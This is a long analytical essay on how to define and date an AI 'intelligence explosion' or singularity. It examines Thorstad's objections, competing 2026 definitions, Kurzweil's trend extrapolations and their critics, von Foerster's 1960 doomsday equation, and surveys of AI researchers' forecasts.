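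Thorstad's best-documented reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 drugs approved by the US regulator. In the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and only enormous increases in labour and capital kept the trend going. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and replacing human researchers with machines does not replenish the supply of easy ideas.

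The standard reply is that machines would increase the number of researchers. Suppose that each doubling of AI ability takes twice as much research as the last, but also lets the same computers do four times as much research. Then every doubling takes half as long as the one before, and growth is hyperbolic even though ideas are getting harder to find. If research capacity only doubled each time, growth would be exponential, and if it rose by less than that, growth would slow down. Thorstad's evidence about drugs and chips therefore helps show how quickly the research needed for each doubling rises, but not how quickly AI would raise research capacity. The ratio of the second rate to the first works like a reproduction number for AI research, with growth speeding up when it is above one, and it has to be measured.

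Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a version of this reply for the whole economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* reports their finding that hyperbolic growth can occur even when the returns to accumulated inputs are as low as 0.68, so that doubling those inputs raises output by only about 60 per cent. The Foundation objects that the finding depends on a very large assumption, that knowledge spillovers fully offset the diminishing returns. The result does show that diminishing returns alone do not rule out hyperbolic growth, but it concerns economic output and cannot simply be carried over to intelligence.

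Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and one-tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a strong objection to a thousandfold surge but not to a tenfold one, which would compress a year of progress into about five weeks.

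He adds that physical constraints eventually stop every growth process. Packed circuits overheat, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. This shows that growth has a ceiling but not how high it is, and Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the limits of what physics allows.

Thorstad's last reason, which also concerns scale, is that exponential growth in hardware has not brought proportional growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would accept. He cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. But whether such gains are modest depends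 on the measure, since a linear rise in a chess rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. More recent evidence is also less favourable to him. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, suggests from accelerating scores across many AI benchmarks that capabilities have lately grown faster than linearly.

Thorstad is most convincing about the evidence that defenders have offered. Chalmers supports the idea that more intelligent designers build proportionately better systems with one comparison, in which a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and nothing much. As Thorstad says, this is a single point from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The comparison also treats intelligence and design ability as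 the same thing, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer without inventing a computer. Growth over many orders of magnitude remains a conjecture. But Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond present knowledge, and several recent definitions require only a short surge.

### Conflicting definitions in 2026

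Two publications released within a fortnight of each other in September 2026 define "intelligence explosion" very differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which summarises a paper by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, defines it as years of AI progress happening in months or less. A tenfold surge in AI progress that lasted two years and then stopped would meet the second definition but not the first. A reader who combined the policy warnings from one paper with the definition from the other would therefore seriously misjudge the risk.

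The looser definition is closer to what governments need to know about, but it has no precise threshold. It could mean two years of progress in eleven months, which is slightly more than double speed, or five years in one month, which is 60 times normal speed. It also needs a baseline, because a "year of progress" at 2016's pace is not the same amount as one at 2026's. Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* reports that a 2023 survey of AI researchers used a more exact definition, a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster over less than five years. Survey answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

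That survey also covered technological progress in general, whereas GovAI's summary concerns progress in AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes the broader view too, and considers the possibility of a century of technological progress in just a few years. Rapid progress in AI need not bring rapid progress in other technologies. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI systems might improve quickly at the narrow skills that AI research rewards without improving much at the broader work the rest of the economy depends on. There could then be an explosion by GovAI's definition while medicine and energy advanced at roughly their usual pace.

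Cunningham and colleagues focus mostly on a milder idea, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even with human labour, computing power and other outside inputs held fixed. Its threshold is the point at which a 1 per cent rise in the level of the technology raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1 per cent. They can also state it in terms of the computation needed to train a system to a given standard, a quantity with natural units, so the scale objection is much weaker. The acceleration need not continue to infinity, because a bottleneck can stop it. Its main weakness is that it is hard to verify, because in practice companies keep adding staff and computers. Researchers therefore have to infer from a model what would have happened if the outside inputs had been held fixed.

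| Definition | Quantity | Threshold or change | Same date for all observers and scales? | Can people tell afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features together (Eden) | Varies by author | Turning point in history | No | Only the arrival of superintelligence |
| Rapid rise to superintelligence (Chalmers) | Intelligence | Far above the cleverest human | Depends on the scale | Roughly |
| Infinity in finite time (Hutter; Cunningham and colleagues) | Intelligence or capability | Infinite value | Exact, but some scales remove it | No |
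| Exponential self-improvement (Walsh) | Intelligence | Start of exponential growth | Depends on the scale | Only with an agreed scale |
| Self-sustaining acceleration (Cunningham and colleagues) | Training efficiency or capability | Response above 1 per cent | Yes, for training efficiency | Only through a model |
| Years of progress in months (GovAI) | AI progress | Imprecise | Depends on the baseline | Yes, roughly |

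None of these definitions fully passes every test. The closest describe a change in the speed of progress, which can happen more than once.

### A series of changes

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Hutter, reach a similar conclusion. They note that people now use "singularity" for any rapid takeoff, and that in natural systems friction usually bends hyperbolic growth into an S-curve well before the point where it would become infinite. If AI progress keeps accelerating, they think it could be wrong to picture a single step when human-level AI enters society. They think it is more apt to expect a series of transformations as AI brings breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another.

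Genewein and colleagues reason partly that superintelligence is far beyond the human level. They reserve the term for systems more capable than large organisations of people, a higher bar than beating the cleverest individual. They estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, has been growing about tenfold a year. Cheaper hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, investment 2.5 and algorithms 3, which multiply to a little over 11. They do not know whether capabilities will rise in proportion to effective computing power or only with its logarithm. If capabilities rise only with the logarithm, society may pass the milestones one at a time, years apart. The proposal is conditional, and a very fast takeoff could still make the whole series feel like a single event.

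Some people think the series has already started. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had begun, but also described technological progress as one smooth exponential curve. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a smooth exponential has no distinct point that could be the horizon.

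Whether Altman was right depends on what he meant. If he meant that AI helps to improve AI, he was right, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI has had such feedback loops for a long time, as most technologies do. If he meant self-sustaining acceleration, he was probably too early. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each additional point on a standard index of AI capability to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, though they stress that the data are very uncertain and that the figure has been rising. Altman may instead have meant that nobody can stop the process any longer. Hutter suggested in 2012 that a singularity might be unavoidable, but he observed that the point of no return depends on how much freedom one attributes to people and societies. Dating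 that point would therefore require a judgement about what people could have done differently, which can't be measured.

A transition can still be real if its boundaries are vague. Historians disagree by decades about when the industrial revolution began, but it happened, and the change was large. Hutter quotes figures from Hanson in which the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the agricultural era, and every 15 years in the industrial one. The last two rates equal growth of roughly 0.08 and 4.7 per cent a year. Estimates of output in the distant past are rough, but a sixtyfold difference is too large to be explained by how output was estimated.

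A change like this also withstands Walsh's objection. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and a shift from one doubling time to another is a bend. The bend falls in the same period however one draws the axes. Hanson has suggested that superhuman machines might bring the next bend, with the economy doubling every month or even every week. At one doubling a month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Once such growth had begun, economists could date its start to within a year or so without agreeing on what intelligence is.

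## Dates drawn from historical trends: Kurzweil, von Foerster and their critics

Ray Kurzweil predicts that AI will reach the human level in 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045. He gets both dates by extending historical trends, above all the falling price of computing. The method needs a quantity that has followed a simple curve for a long time, a reason to expect the curve to continue, and a level at which something important happens. Critics have attacked Kurzweil on all three points. Three researchers at the University of Illinois had already applied the method to world population in 1960, and the date they obtained, 13 November 2026, has just passed.

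### The law of accelerating returns

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil argues that an evolutionary process, biological or technological, uses the products of one stage to create the next. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that run on older ones. Any single technology follows an S-curve. As it approaches its limit, researchers and investors have more reason to develop a substitute, which starts a new S-curve from a higher level. He claims that progress across successive technologies therefore continues exponentially, even though each one levels off.

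His main evidence is the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. He traced it back to about 1900 through five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth. In the 2001 essay, he gave the doubling time as three years from 1910 to 1950, two years from 1950 to 1966, and one year by the time he wrote. If doubling times shrink like this, growth is faster than exponential.

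*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), in which Kurzweil restated his dates, reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power, after inflation, as it had some 18 years earlier, in 2005. That is a doubling about every 16 months. The trend has lasted much longer than many people expected. But this rate is no faster than the yearly doubling of 2001, so the newer figures support exponential growth but not the continued shortening of doubling times.

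The best-known result of the law is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000. This assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives 20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240 = 20,460 years, while smooth growth gives about 14,800. Half of the total arrives in the 2090s, so the claim depends heavily on the doubling continuing until the end of the century. If the doubling stopped in 2050 and the rate then stayed constant, the total would be about 2,200 years. Nobody has a way to measure a "year of progress", so the figure is best read as an illustration of compound growth.

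### From computing power to 2029 and 2045

Predicting the date of human-level AI from a trend in computing also requires an estimate of how much computation the brain does. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, says that four methods of estimating the computation needed to simulate all regions of the brain gave between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that he uses the highest figure to be cautious. This hundredfold range is between six and seven doublings, so it changes the predicted date by only about nine years if computing doubles every 16 months.

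Software is the harder part. Kurzweil argued that the brain's design is far simpler than the brain itself, because the design is contained in the genome, which he estimated at only 30 to 100 million bytes after compression. He expected researchers to work out the operating principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years. Those twenty years ended in 2026, and neuroscientists are still far from doing so. This weakens his account of how AI would be developed more than it weakens his date, since he offered the brain as proof that suitable methods exist, not as their only source. Developers built the leading AI systems by training large neural networks on data, which didn't require a map of the brain.

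In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil chose 2045 as the year in which the machine intelligence created annually would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. His 2024 book describes 2045 as the year by which people who have merged with AI will have expanded their intelligence a millionfold. These thresholds measure different things, and he gives no reason why something decisive should happen at either one. If he had chosen a trillion instead of a billion, the same method with a doubling every 16 months would have put the singularity 13 years later.

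### Why an exponential has no knee

Kurzweil often writes of the "knee" of an exponential curve, where growth seems to turn abruptly upwards, and he has placed the present close to it. A few lines of algebra show that there is no such place. Suppose that a quantity doubles every *d* years, so that y(t) = A × 2^(t/d). Then *s* years later it is

y(t + s) = A × 2^((t + s)/d) = 2^(s/d) × y(t).

Shifting an exponential curve along the time axis is therefore equivalent to multiplying it by a constant. If a quantity doubles every two years, a 20-year shift multiplies it by 1,024. A chart that ends in 2026 looks exactly like one that ends in 2006 if each is scaled so that its final value is at the top. In both, the curve is at one thirty-second of its full height ten years before the end and climbs through the entire upper half in the last two years. The knee therefore appears a few years before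 the end of the chart, whichever year the chart ends.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly based a general objection on this fact in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. If the singularity is the near-vertical part of an exponential on an ordinary chart, it will appear at whatever date the chart ends. Kelly illustrates this with a series of charts by Philip Winston. The first shows progress shooting upwards in 30 years' time. Extending the axis by ten years makes that rise look flat, and a new steep rise appears at the new end of the chart. The same happens with every further extension.

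Kurzweil accepted the mathematics. He replied that an exponential looks the same everywhere but becomes explosive in its effects once it reaches "transformative levels". His example was the early internet. When the Arpanet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million. The curve had the same shape on a logarithmic chart, but this time the growth changed ordinary life.

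This is a good answer to Kelly, but it means the shape of the curve doesn't help determine the date. The internet mattered more at 80 million nodes because 80 million is a noticeable share of the world's people and firms, so predicting when a network will transform the world requires knowing the world's size. Forecasting the singularity similarly requires knowing what machines at each level can do, which can't be derived from the algebra.

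Kurzweil also said that he had never meant a point of infinity. He compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite, and thought people could still reason about what lies beyond it. He ended by agreeing with Kelly that the singularity is not a discrete event. This answers the complaint that an exponential never becomes infinite, but it makes 2045 a chosen point on a smooth curve, with its placement uncertain by at least a decade.

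### The countdown chart

A second kind of evidence in Kurzweil's books does seem to converge on a date. The chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots milestones in the history of life and technology on two logarithmic axes, one showing how long ago each milestone occurred and the other showing the time until the next. The points fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) reproduces a standard version of the list, with 27 entries from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. About 1.6 million years separate the first stone tools from the emergence of *Homo sapiens*. Agriculture came about 6,000 years before the wheel and writing, and the industrial revolution about 125 years before modern physics.

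Kurzweil's chart stopped roughly 30 years before he published it. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, the singularity fell at about the time he was drawing. Kelly concluded that such a chart would show a singularity at about the time it was drawn in any period, so one made by Benjamin Franklin in 1800 would have shown it in 1800.

Kelly is right that a chart measuring time backwards from the present can only converge on the present, because its axis ends there. But he overstates the case when he says that every function will show a singularity on such a chart. Milestones that came once a century would give a flat line. A sloping line means either that milestones really have come faster or that people remember recent ones better. Franklin's chart could in principle show which explanation is right. If real milestones converge on the 2020s, a chart of everything up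 to 1800 should flatten near its right-hand edge, with gaps of about a century. If people just remember recent milestones better, the line should plunge towards 1800 as Kurzweil's does towards the present. Nobody has Franklin's list, but a historian could try the test on old encyclopaedias.

Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", because a straight line can be continued only if the time axis is linear. He wrote that the chart's sole purpose was to show that the pace of change had increased. This is a fair defence of the chart, but it fits poorly with the word "countdown" in the chart's title, which implies that the trend can be extended to a future event.

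The choice of milestones is a bigger problem, because the data are the gaps between them, which depend on how events are grouped. Kurzweil combined 15 lists from different sources so as not to depend on his own judgement, but the compilers tend to choose and group events in similar ways. The standard list treats modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane as one milestone. Counting them separately would make progress in the twentieth century look much faster, and merging them with the industrial revolution would make it look slower. The list also has nothing between the fall of Rome and the Renaissance, a gap of 900 years in which a historian of China or the Islamic world would find milestones.

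Kelly made two further objections that do not depend on charts. First, people may not be intelligent enough to start the process, just as a chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but cannot build a mind better than its own. Kurzweil answered that chimpanzees lack the hands and brains for technology, whereas people have already simulated parts of the brain. Second, Kelly suspected that people in the middle of such a transition would not notice it, just as the first speakers did not notice the invention of language. That seems doubtful if the change takes years, because people would live through all of it, but more plausible if it takes centuries.

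### Modis and the ceiling on growth

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, thinks Kurzweil's trends are not exponential. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), he argues that all natural growth follows S-curves. Kurzweil grants this for individual technologies but answers that new S-curves replace the old ones. Modis replies that the overall envelope of a chain of S-curves is also an S-curve.

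Modis then estimates how much growth is left. An exponential exceeds its matching S-curve by 15 per cent when the S-curve reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, and he takes this as the latest point at which people could still confuse the two. If growth is at that point now, the ceiling is only about seven times the present level. For the earliest point, he argues that a process below roughly a tenth of its final size cannot seriously affect society, just as a seedling below a tenth of a tree's height can still be eaten by a rabbit. As a historical check, he uses the early 1930s, when cars had replaced horses in the United States. Cumulative American oil production was then at 7 per cent of its eventual ceiling on his curve, which left room for it to grow 14-fold. On these estimates, growth after Kurzweil's "knee" would be between seven- and fourteenfold, about one order of magnitude, which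 is far too little for a singularity.

The argument is circular because it assumes that computing is now at about a tenth of its ceiling, which would leave about a tenfold increase. The ceiling can hardly be estimated from early growth, and the claim that nothing matters to society until it reaches a tenth of its final size generalises from a few cases.

Several of Modis's own ceilings have now failed:

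- **Transistors.** He expected the number on a microprocessor to rise less than eightfold before levelling off in the 2020s. The chip whose forthcoming launch he counted in favour of his curve, Intel's Poulson, had about 3 billion. The figure of 114 billion that Thorstad gives for 2022 is more than 35 times as many. These are different kinds of chip, but that does not explain a gap of this size.
- **Internet users.** He put the ceiling at 72 per cent of the population in the United States, where he thought growth was over, and for the time being at 33 per cent outside America and the European Union. More than two-thirds of the world's people are now online.
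- **Windows.** He took Windows XP, which lasted over five years, as the longest-lived version of Microsoft's operating system there would be, with ever shorter lives to follow. Windows 10 went more than six years without a successor.

World population shows the difficulty most clearly. Modis fitted an S-curve to the data since 1900, and it flattened out during this century. When he used data since the time of Christ instead, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent. He is probably right that every growth process has a ceiling, but his record suggests that nobody can find it by fitting an S-curve to early data.

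Modis's criticism of the milestones is stronger. He calculated that if the pattern in Kurzweil's list had continued, 2025 alone would have contained more milestones than the whole twentieth century, and that some were already overdue by 2012. A great deal happened in AI in 2025, but it would be hard to name even three events from that year on the scale of modern physics, the transistor and the internet, which are the standard list's entries for the twentieth century. So either the acceleration has stopped, or people do not recognise milestones until long afterwards, in which case the recent end of any such list is unreliable.

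He also warns that a high correlation does not show that a curve describes the data well. Kurzweil supported his exponential fit to American economic output with a correlation close to one, but any two sloping straight lines have a perfect correlation, even if one is nearly flat and the other nearly vertical. On a stricter measure of error, an S-curve fitted American output up to about 2010 three times better than an exponential did.

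A defender of the singularity can answer part of this criticism. An exponential has no special date, but the economy has not grown exponentially over the long run. Its growth rate has risen, as in Hanson's figures for the farming and industrial eras. A hyperbola fitted to such data goes to infinity at a finite date, and changing the chart's axes does not change that date. Von Foerster and his colleagues used this kind of curve.

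### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian American physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. With Mora and Amiot, two colleagues from the department of electrical engineering at Illinois, he collected 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years. Their article, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", appeared in *Science* on 4 November 1960.

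In the simplest model of population, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, numbers grow exponentially until food runs out. Bacteria in a dish behave like this. As the mathematician Hart (2026), in *News just in*, explains, the article's starting point was that people, unlike bacteria, can think. They invent medicines and farming methods, and share them. A larger population can therefore keep more of its members alive, so the growth rate itself rises with numbers. In its simplest form this gives

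dN/dt = N²/C,

where N is the population and C a constant. The yearly growth rate is then N/C. With the fitted value of C, about 179 billion, a population of one billion grows by 0.6 per cent a year, three billion by 1.7 per cent and six billion by 3.4 per cent. The solution is a hyperbola:

N = C/(t₀ − t).

Here t₀ is the year in which N becomes infinite. Von Foerster and his colleagues estimated the exponent of t₀ − t from the data. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that they obtained 0.99, almost exactly the exponent of 1 in the simple formula, with t₀ at 2026.87.

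As on any such hyperbola, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would take about 33 years. In 2016, with 11 years left, it would take about five years, and at the end of 2025, about five months. Critics soon pointed out that a population cannot double in less time than it takes to have a baby. The formula's doubling time fell below nine months around the middle of 2025, so it was already predictable in 1960 that the formula would fail at least a year and a half before doomsday.

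Von Foerster chose the precise day as a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the population mathematician Joel Cohen, who notes that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday and that von Foerster's article gives an error of plus or minus five and a half years. This puts the singularity between May 2021 and May 2032. According to a *Science* news report that appears in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), von Foerster looked for a suitable date near the middle of that period and found a Friday the 13th.

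### Three good decades

The table compares the formula with the United Nations' population estimates. The last column gives the growth rate the formula implies.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
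| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% |

For 30 years the formula did well, and it erred by underestimating the population. Harold Dorn, a public health expert, had written in 1962 that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time. But in 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", one of several checks listed in his *Papers on World Population*. In 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, the population was still slightly above the forecast, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*.

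Later writers disagree about when the forecast went wrong. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter around 1993, but *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* dates the growing divergence from the late 1970s. Both can be right, because the later date fits a comparison of total populations and the earlier one a comparison of growth rates. The real population's growth rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula's rate passed 2 per cent in 1977 and kept rising. The real population had started ahead, so the formula's total did not catch up until about 1994.

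The feedback had therefore stopped working by the late 1960s, when more people no longer meant faster growth, but the total population in 1987 still fit the doomsday equation well. The same could happen with a trend in AI, so a total that is on schedule is weak evidence that the process behind it is still accelerating.

### Why the forecast failed

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, writes the feedback as two linked equations, which help to show where it broke down. One variable is population, and the other represents the accumulated achievements of civilisation, such as knowledge, technology and infrastructure. Each grows faster the more there is of the other, and together the equations give hyperbolic growth.

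The second link held, since a larger population went on producing more knowledge, but the first link failed. Von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children", Cohen says. The global birth rate has roughly halved since 1960 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). Modis thinks that deliberate policy had little to do with this decline outside China, and that rising living standards gave people things they preferred to having more children. If so, the feedback ended because of the wealth it produced. The population is now about 8.3 billion, and the worry in dozens of countries is too few births (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

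*Science* marked the anniversary with a reflection by the economist Javier Birchenall. He concludes, as quoted by Slashdot, that the failure is a cautionary tale about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Yakovenko's results support this reading. He refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that the fast hyperbola holds only from about 1700 to 2000. A much slower curve fits the previous eleven thousand years better, and extending it would put today's population at about 0.8 billion. He attributes the change to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. On this view, von Foerster and his colleagues mistook the growth pattern of three unusual centuries for a law that had held for two thousand years.

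The computer scientist Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and talked to him about the article, thinks Birchenall missed the joke. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) says that in the article's discussion, von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat", a kind of thermostat for population. According to Rocha, von Foerster's intended lesson was that past data cannot predict a system that adapts, and that people should control their numbers before finite resources did.

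The evidence mostly favours Rocha. The article's subtitle says only that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has grown. Time's 1960 report, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, said that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinity and was using it to draw attention to accelerating growth. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found that he had trained as a magician and enjoyed the performance. An early draft of the article had humanity choking to death on the predicted date, which the published version changed to people being "squeezed to death". But von Foerster defended the article seriously in print, and MacEachern does not think the papers settle what he wanted. They do not show, for instance, whether the people-stat meant access to birth control or something coercive.

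Birchenall's warning still applies to anyone who takes such a curve literally. Von Foerster and his co-authors expected population growth to slow, but their equation has no term for a slowdown. They could say that growth would have to slow before 2026, but not when, or whether the cause would be famine, crowding or contraception. For most purposes, the timing and cause were the important questions.

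Yakovenko suggests that hyperbolic growth should break down when the time left before the singularity becomes comparable with a human lifetime, because a population cannot renew itself much faster than that. For a singularity in the late 2020s, this puts the breakdown in about the 1960s, which is when it happened. He worked out the rule afterwards, and one case cannot confirm it. The rule is consistent with the general condition from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that each trip around the loop must be shorter than the last.

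### Later fits to output and evolution

Researchers have continued to fit hyperbolas to long-run data. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, compared several population models with the record. He preferred the approach of the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza, who altered the hyperbola so that growth peaks and the population then levels off. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's formula because it puts the singularity too early, and proposes one in which the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then declines.

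Yakovenko's curve fits the population data closely from 1700 to 2023, but its forecast already looks doubtful. The United Nations' figure of 8.3 billion is above his maximum, although he used World Bank numbers, which run slightly lower. The curve is also symmetrical by construction, so it falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. For that to happen, deaths would have to exceed births by about 1 per cent of the population every year for three decades, whereas the UN expects growth to continue until late in the century.

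Bellina and colleagues also model world output, which in their model grows in proportion to both population and output itself. Historically, output has been roughly proportional to the square of population, so it follows a steeper hyperbola, C/(t₀ − t)², and quadruples whenever the remaining time halves. The curve fits the period from 700 to 2018 quite well on a logarithmic chart. This is the strongest form of the claim that growth has been faster than exponential, and it is broadly right about the past but has predicted dates badly. An earlier fit to output per person put the singularity in 2005, and Bellina and colleagues regard that date's closeness to the 2008 financial crisis as a coincidence. World output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and has grown by about 3 per cent a year since, so this acceleration also seems to have ended around the time that population growth peaked.

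Fits to evolutionary milestones give dates that are still ahead. For the 27 milestones of the standard list, the number per year follows 2.054/(2029 − t), and a separate list of 20 transitions by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gives 2027. The two lists share many entries, including the origin of life and the Cambrian explosion, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Bellina and colleagues count the ages on the first list back from 2020, which puts the 50-year-old entry for the transistor and the structure of DNA in 1970. These discoveries date from 1947 and 1953, so the ages make better sense counted from 2000. Moving the starting point of such a list by 20 years moves the fitted singularity by the same amount.

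Taken literally, the formula for milestones has their rate going to infinity, but their total rises only logarithmically, by about five each time the remaining years fall by a factor of ten. It predicts only about five milestones between 1929 and 2019, and another five between 2019 and early 2028. Someone could check that if historians agreed beforehand on what counts as a milestone.

Bellina and colleagues favour hyperbolic models as descriptions but are sceptical of the dates they give, because the fitted year depends strongly on where the data end. A fit to population figures up to the year 800 would have put the singularity about 300 years ahead, while a fit to figures up to 1800 would have put it only about 30 years ahead. The doomsday equation also fails for the distant past, since it implies that there was just one human being nearly 200 billion years ago, long before the universe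 began.

They also point out that the infinity comes from treating time as continuous. Real populations and inventions change in steps. When the same feedback is computed in yearly steps, the numbers become enormous but stay finite in every year, and nothing special happens at t₀. The singular date doesn't reliably indicate when growth will slow, because the model contains none of the limits that would slow it.

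Bellina and colleagues explain American patents with the same kind of mechanism as the milestones, the recombination of things that already exist. But the number of technological categories that inventors could combine grew only linearly for most of the record, and the number of patents has grown exponentially since the late nineteenth century, with no singularity at any date. So a process in which inventions lead to further inventions can produce either exponential growth or growth toward a singularity, depending on how quickly the number of things to combine increases.

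A good fit can show that, over the period it covers, the growth rate rose as the population or economy got bigger. This is evidence of a feedback, and against the claim that nothing ever grows faster than exponentially. The fit cannot show that the feedback will last, because the data come from the time when it was working. In the 1970s a forecaster would have learned more about 2026 from birth rates in a few dozen countries than from any curve fitted to world population.

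## Surveys and forecasts of when it will happen

Forecasters can fit a curve to past data, or they can ask people who know the technology when they expect machines to overtake humans. Respondents would have different events in mind if asked when the singularity will happen, so survey designers ask about something more definite, such as when machines will do every task better than people. The answers are forecasts of that milestone and leave open whether a singularity would follow.

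### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In autumn 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses, from 15 per cent of those contacted.

The survey defined human-level performance in two ways. A question about "high-level machine intelligence", answered by 1,714 people, defined it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A question about "full automation of labor", answered by 774 people, defined it as the point when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

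Each respondent gave three pairs, each with one year and one probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve reaches 50 per cent in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

These dates seem to be in the wrong order. If occupations are made up of tasks, machines that do every task better than people could also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but respondents put it 69 years later. Respondents also put full automation later in the 2022 survey and in the 2016 survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes.

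| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance: all tasks | 50% chance: all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but list several possibilities. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made complete automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have considered physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks.

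Even the format of the answer made a large difference. People who filled in the years for fixed probabilities gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance within 17 years, while those who filled in the probabilities for fixed years gave it the same chance within 34 years.

The gap shows that respondents had no stable opinion about timing, and that their answers depended heavily on the description they read. I don't think it proves that questions about timing are ill-posed, though a critic could cite it that way. "Machines can do every task better and more cheaply" states a threshold, and people could at least roughly establish afterwards that machines had crossed it, so the event can have a date even if nobody has a stable opinion about when it will happen.

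The 2047 forecast is therefore weak evidence about when machines will reach this level. Changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier, so researchers' expectations had shifted.

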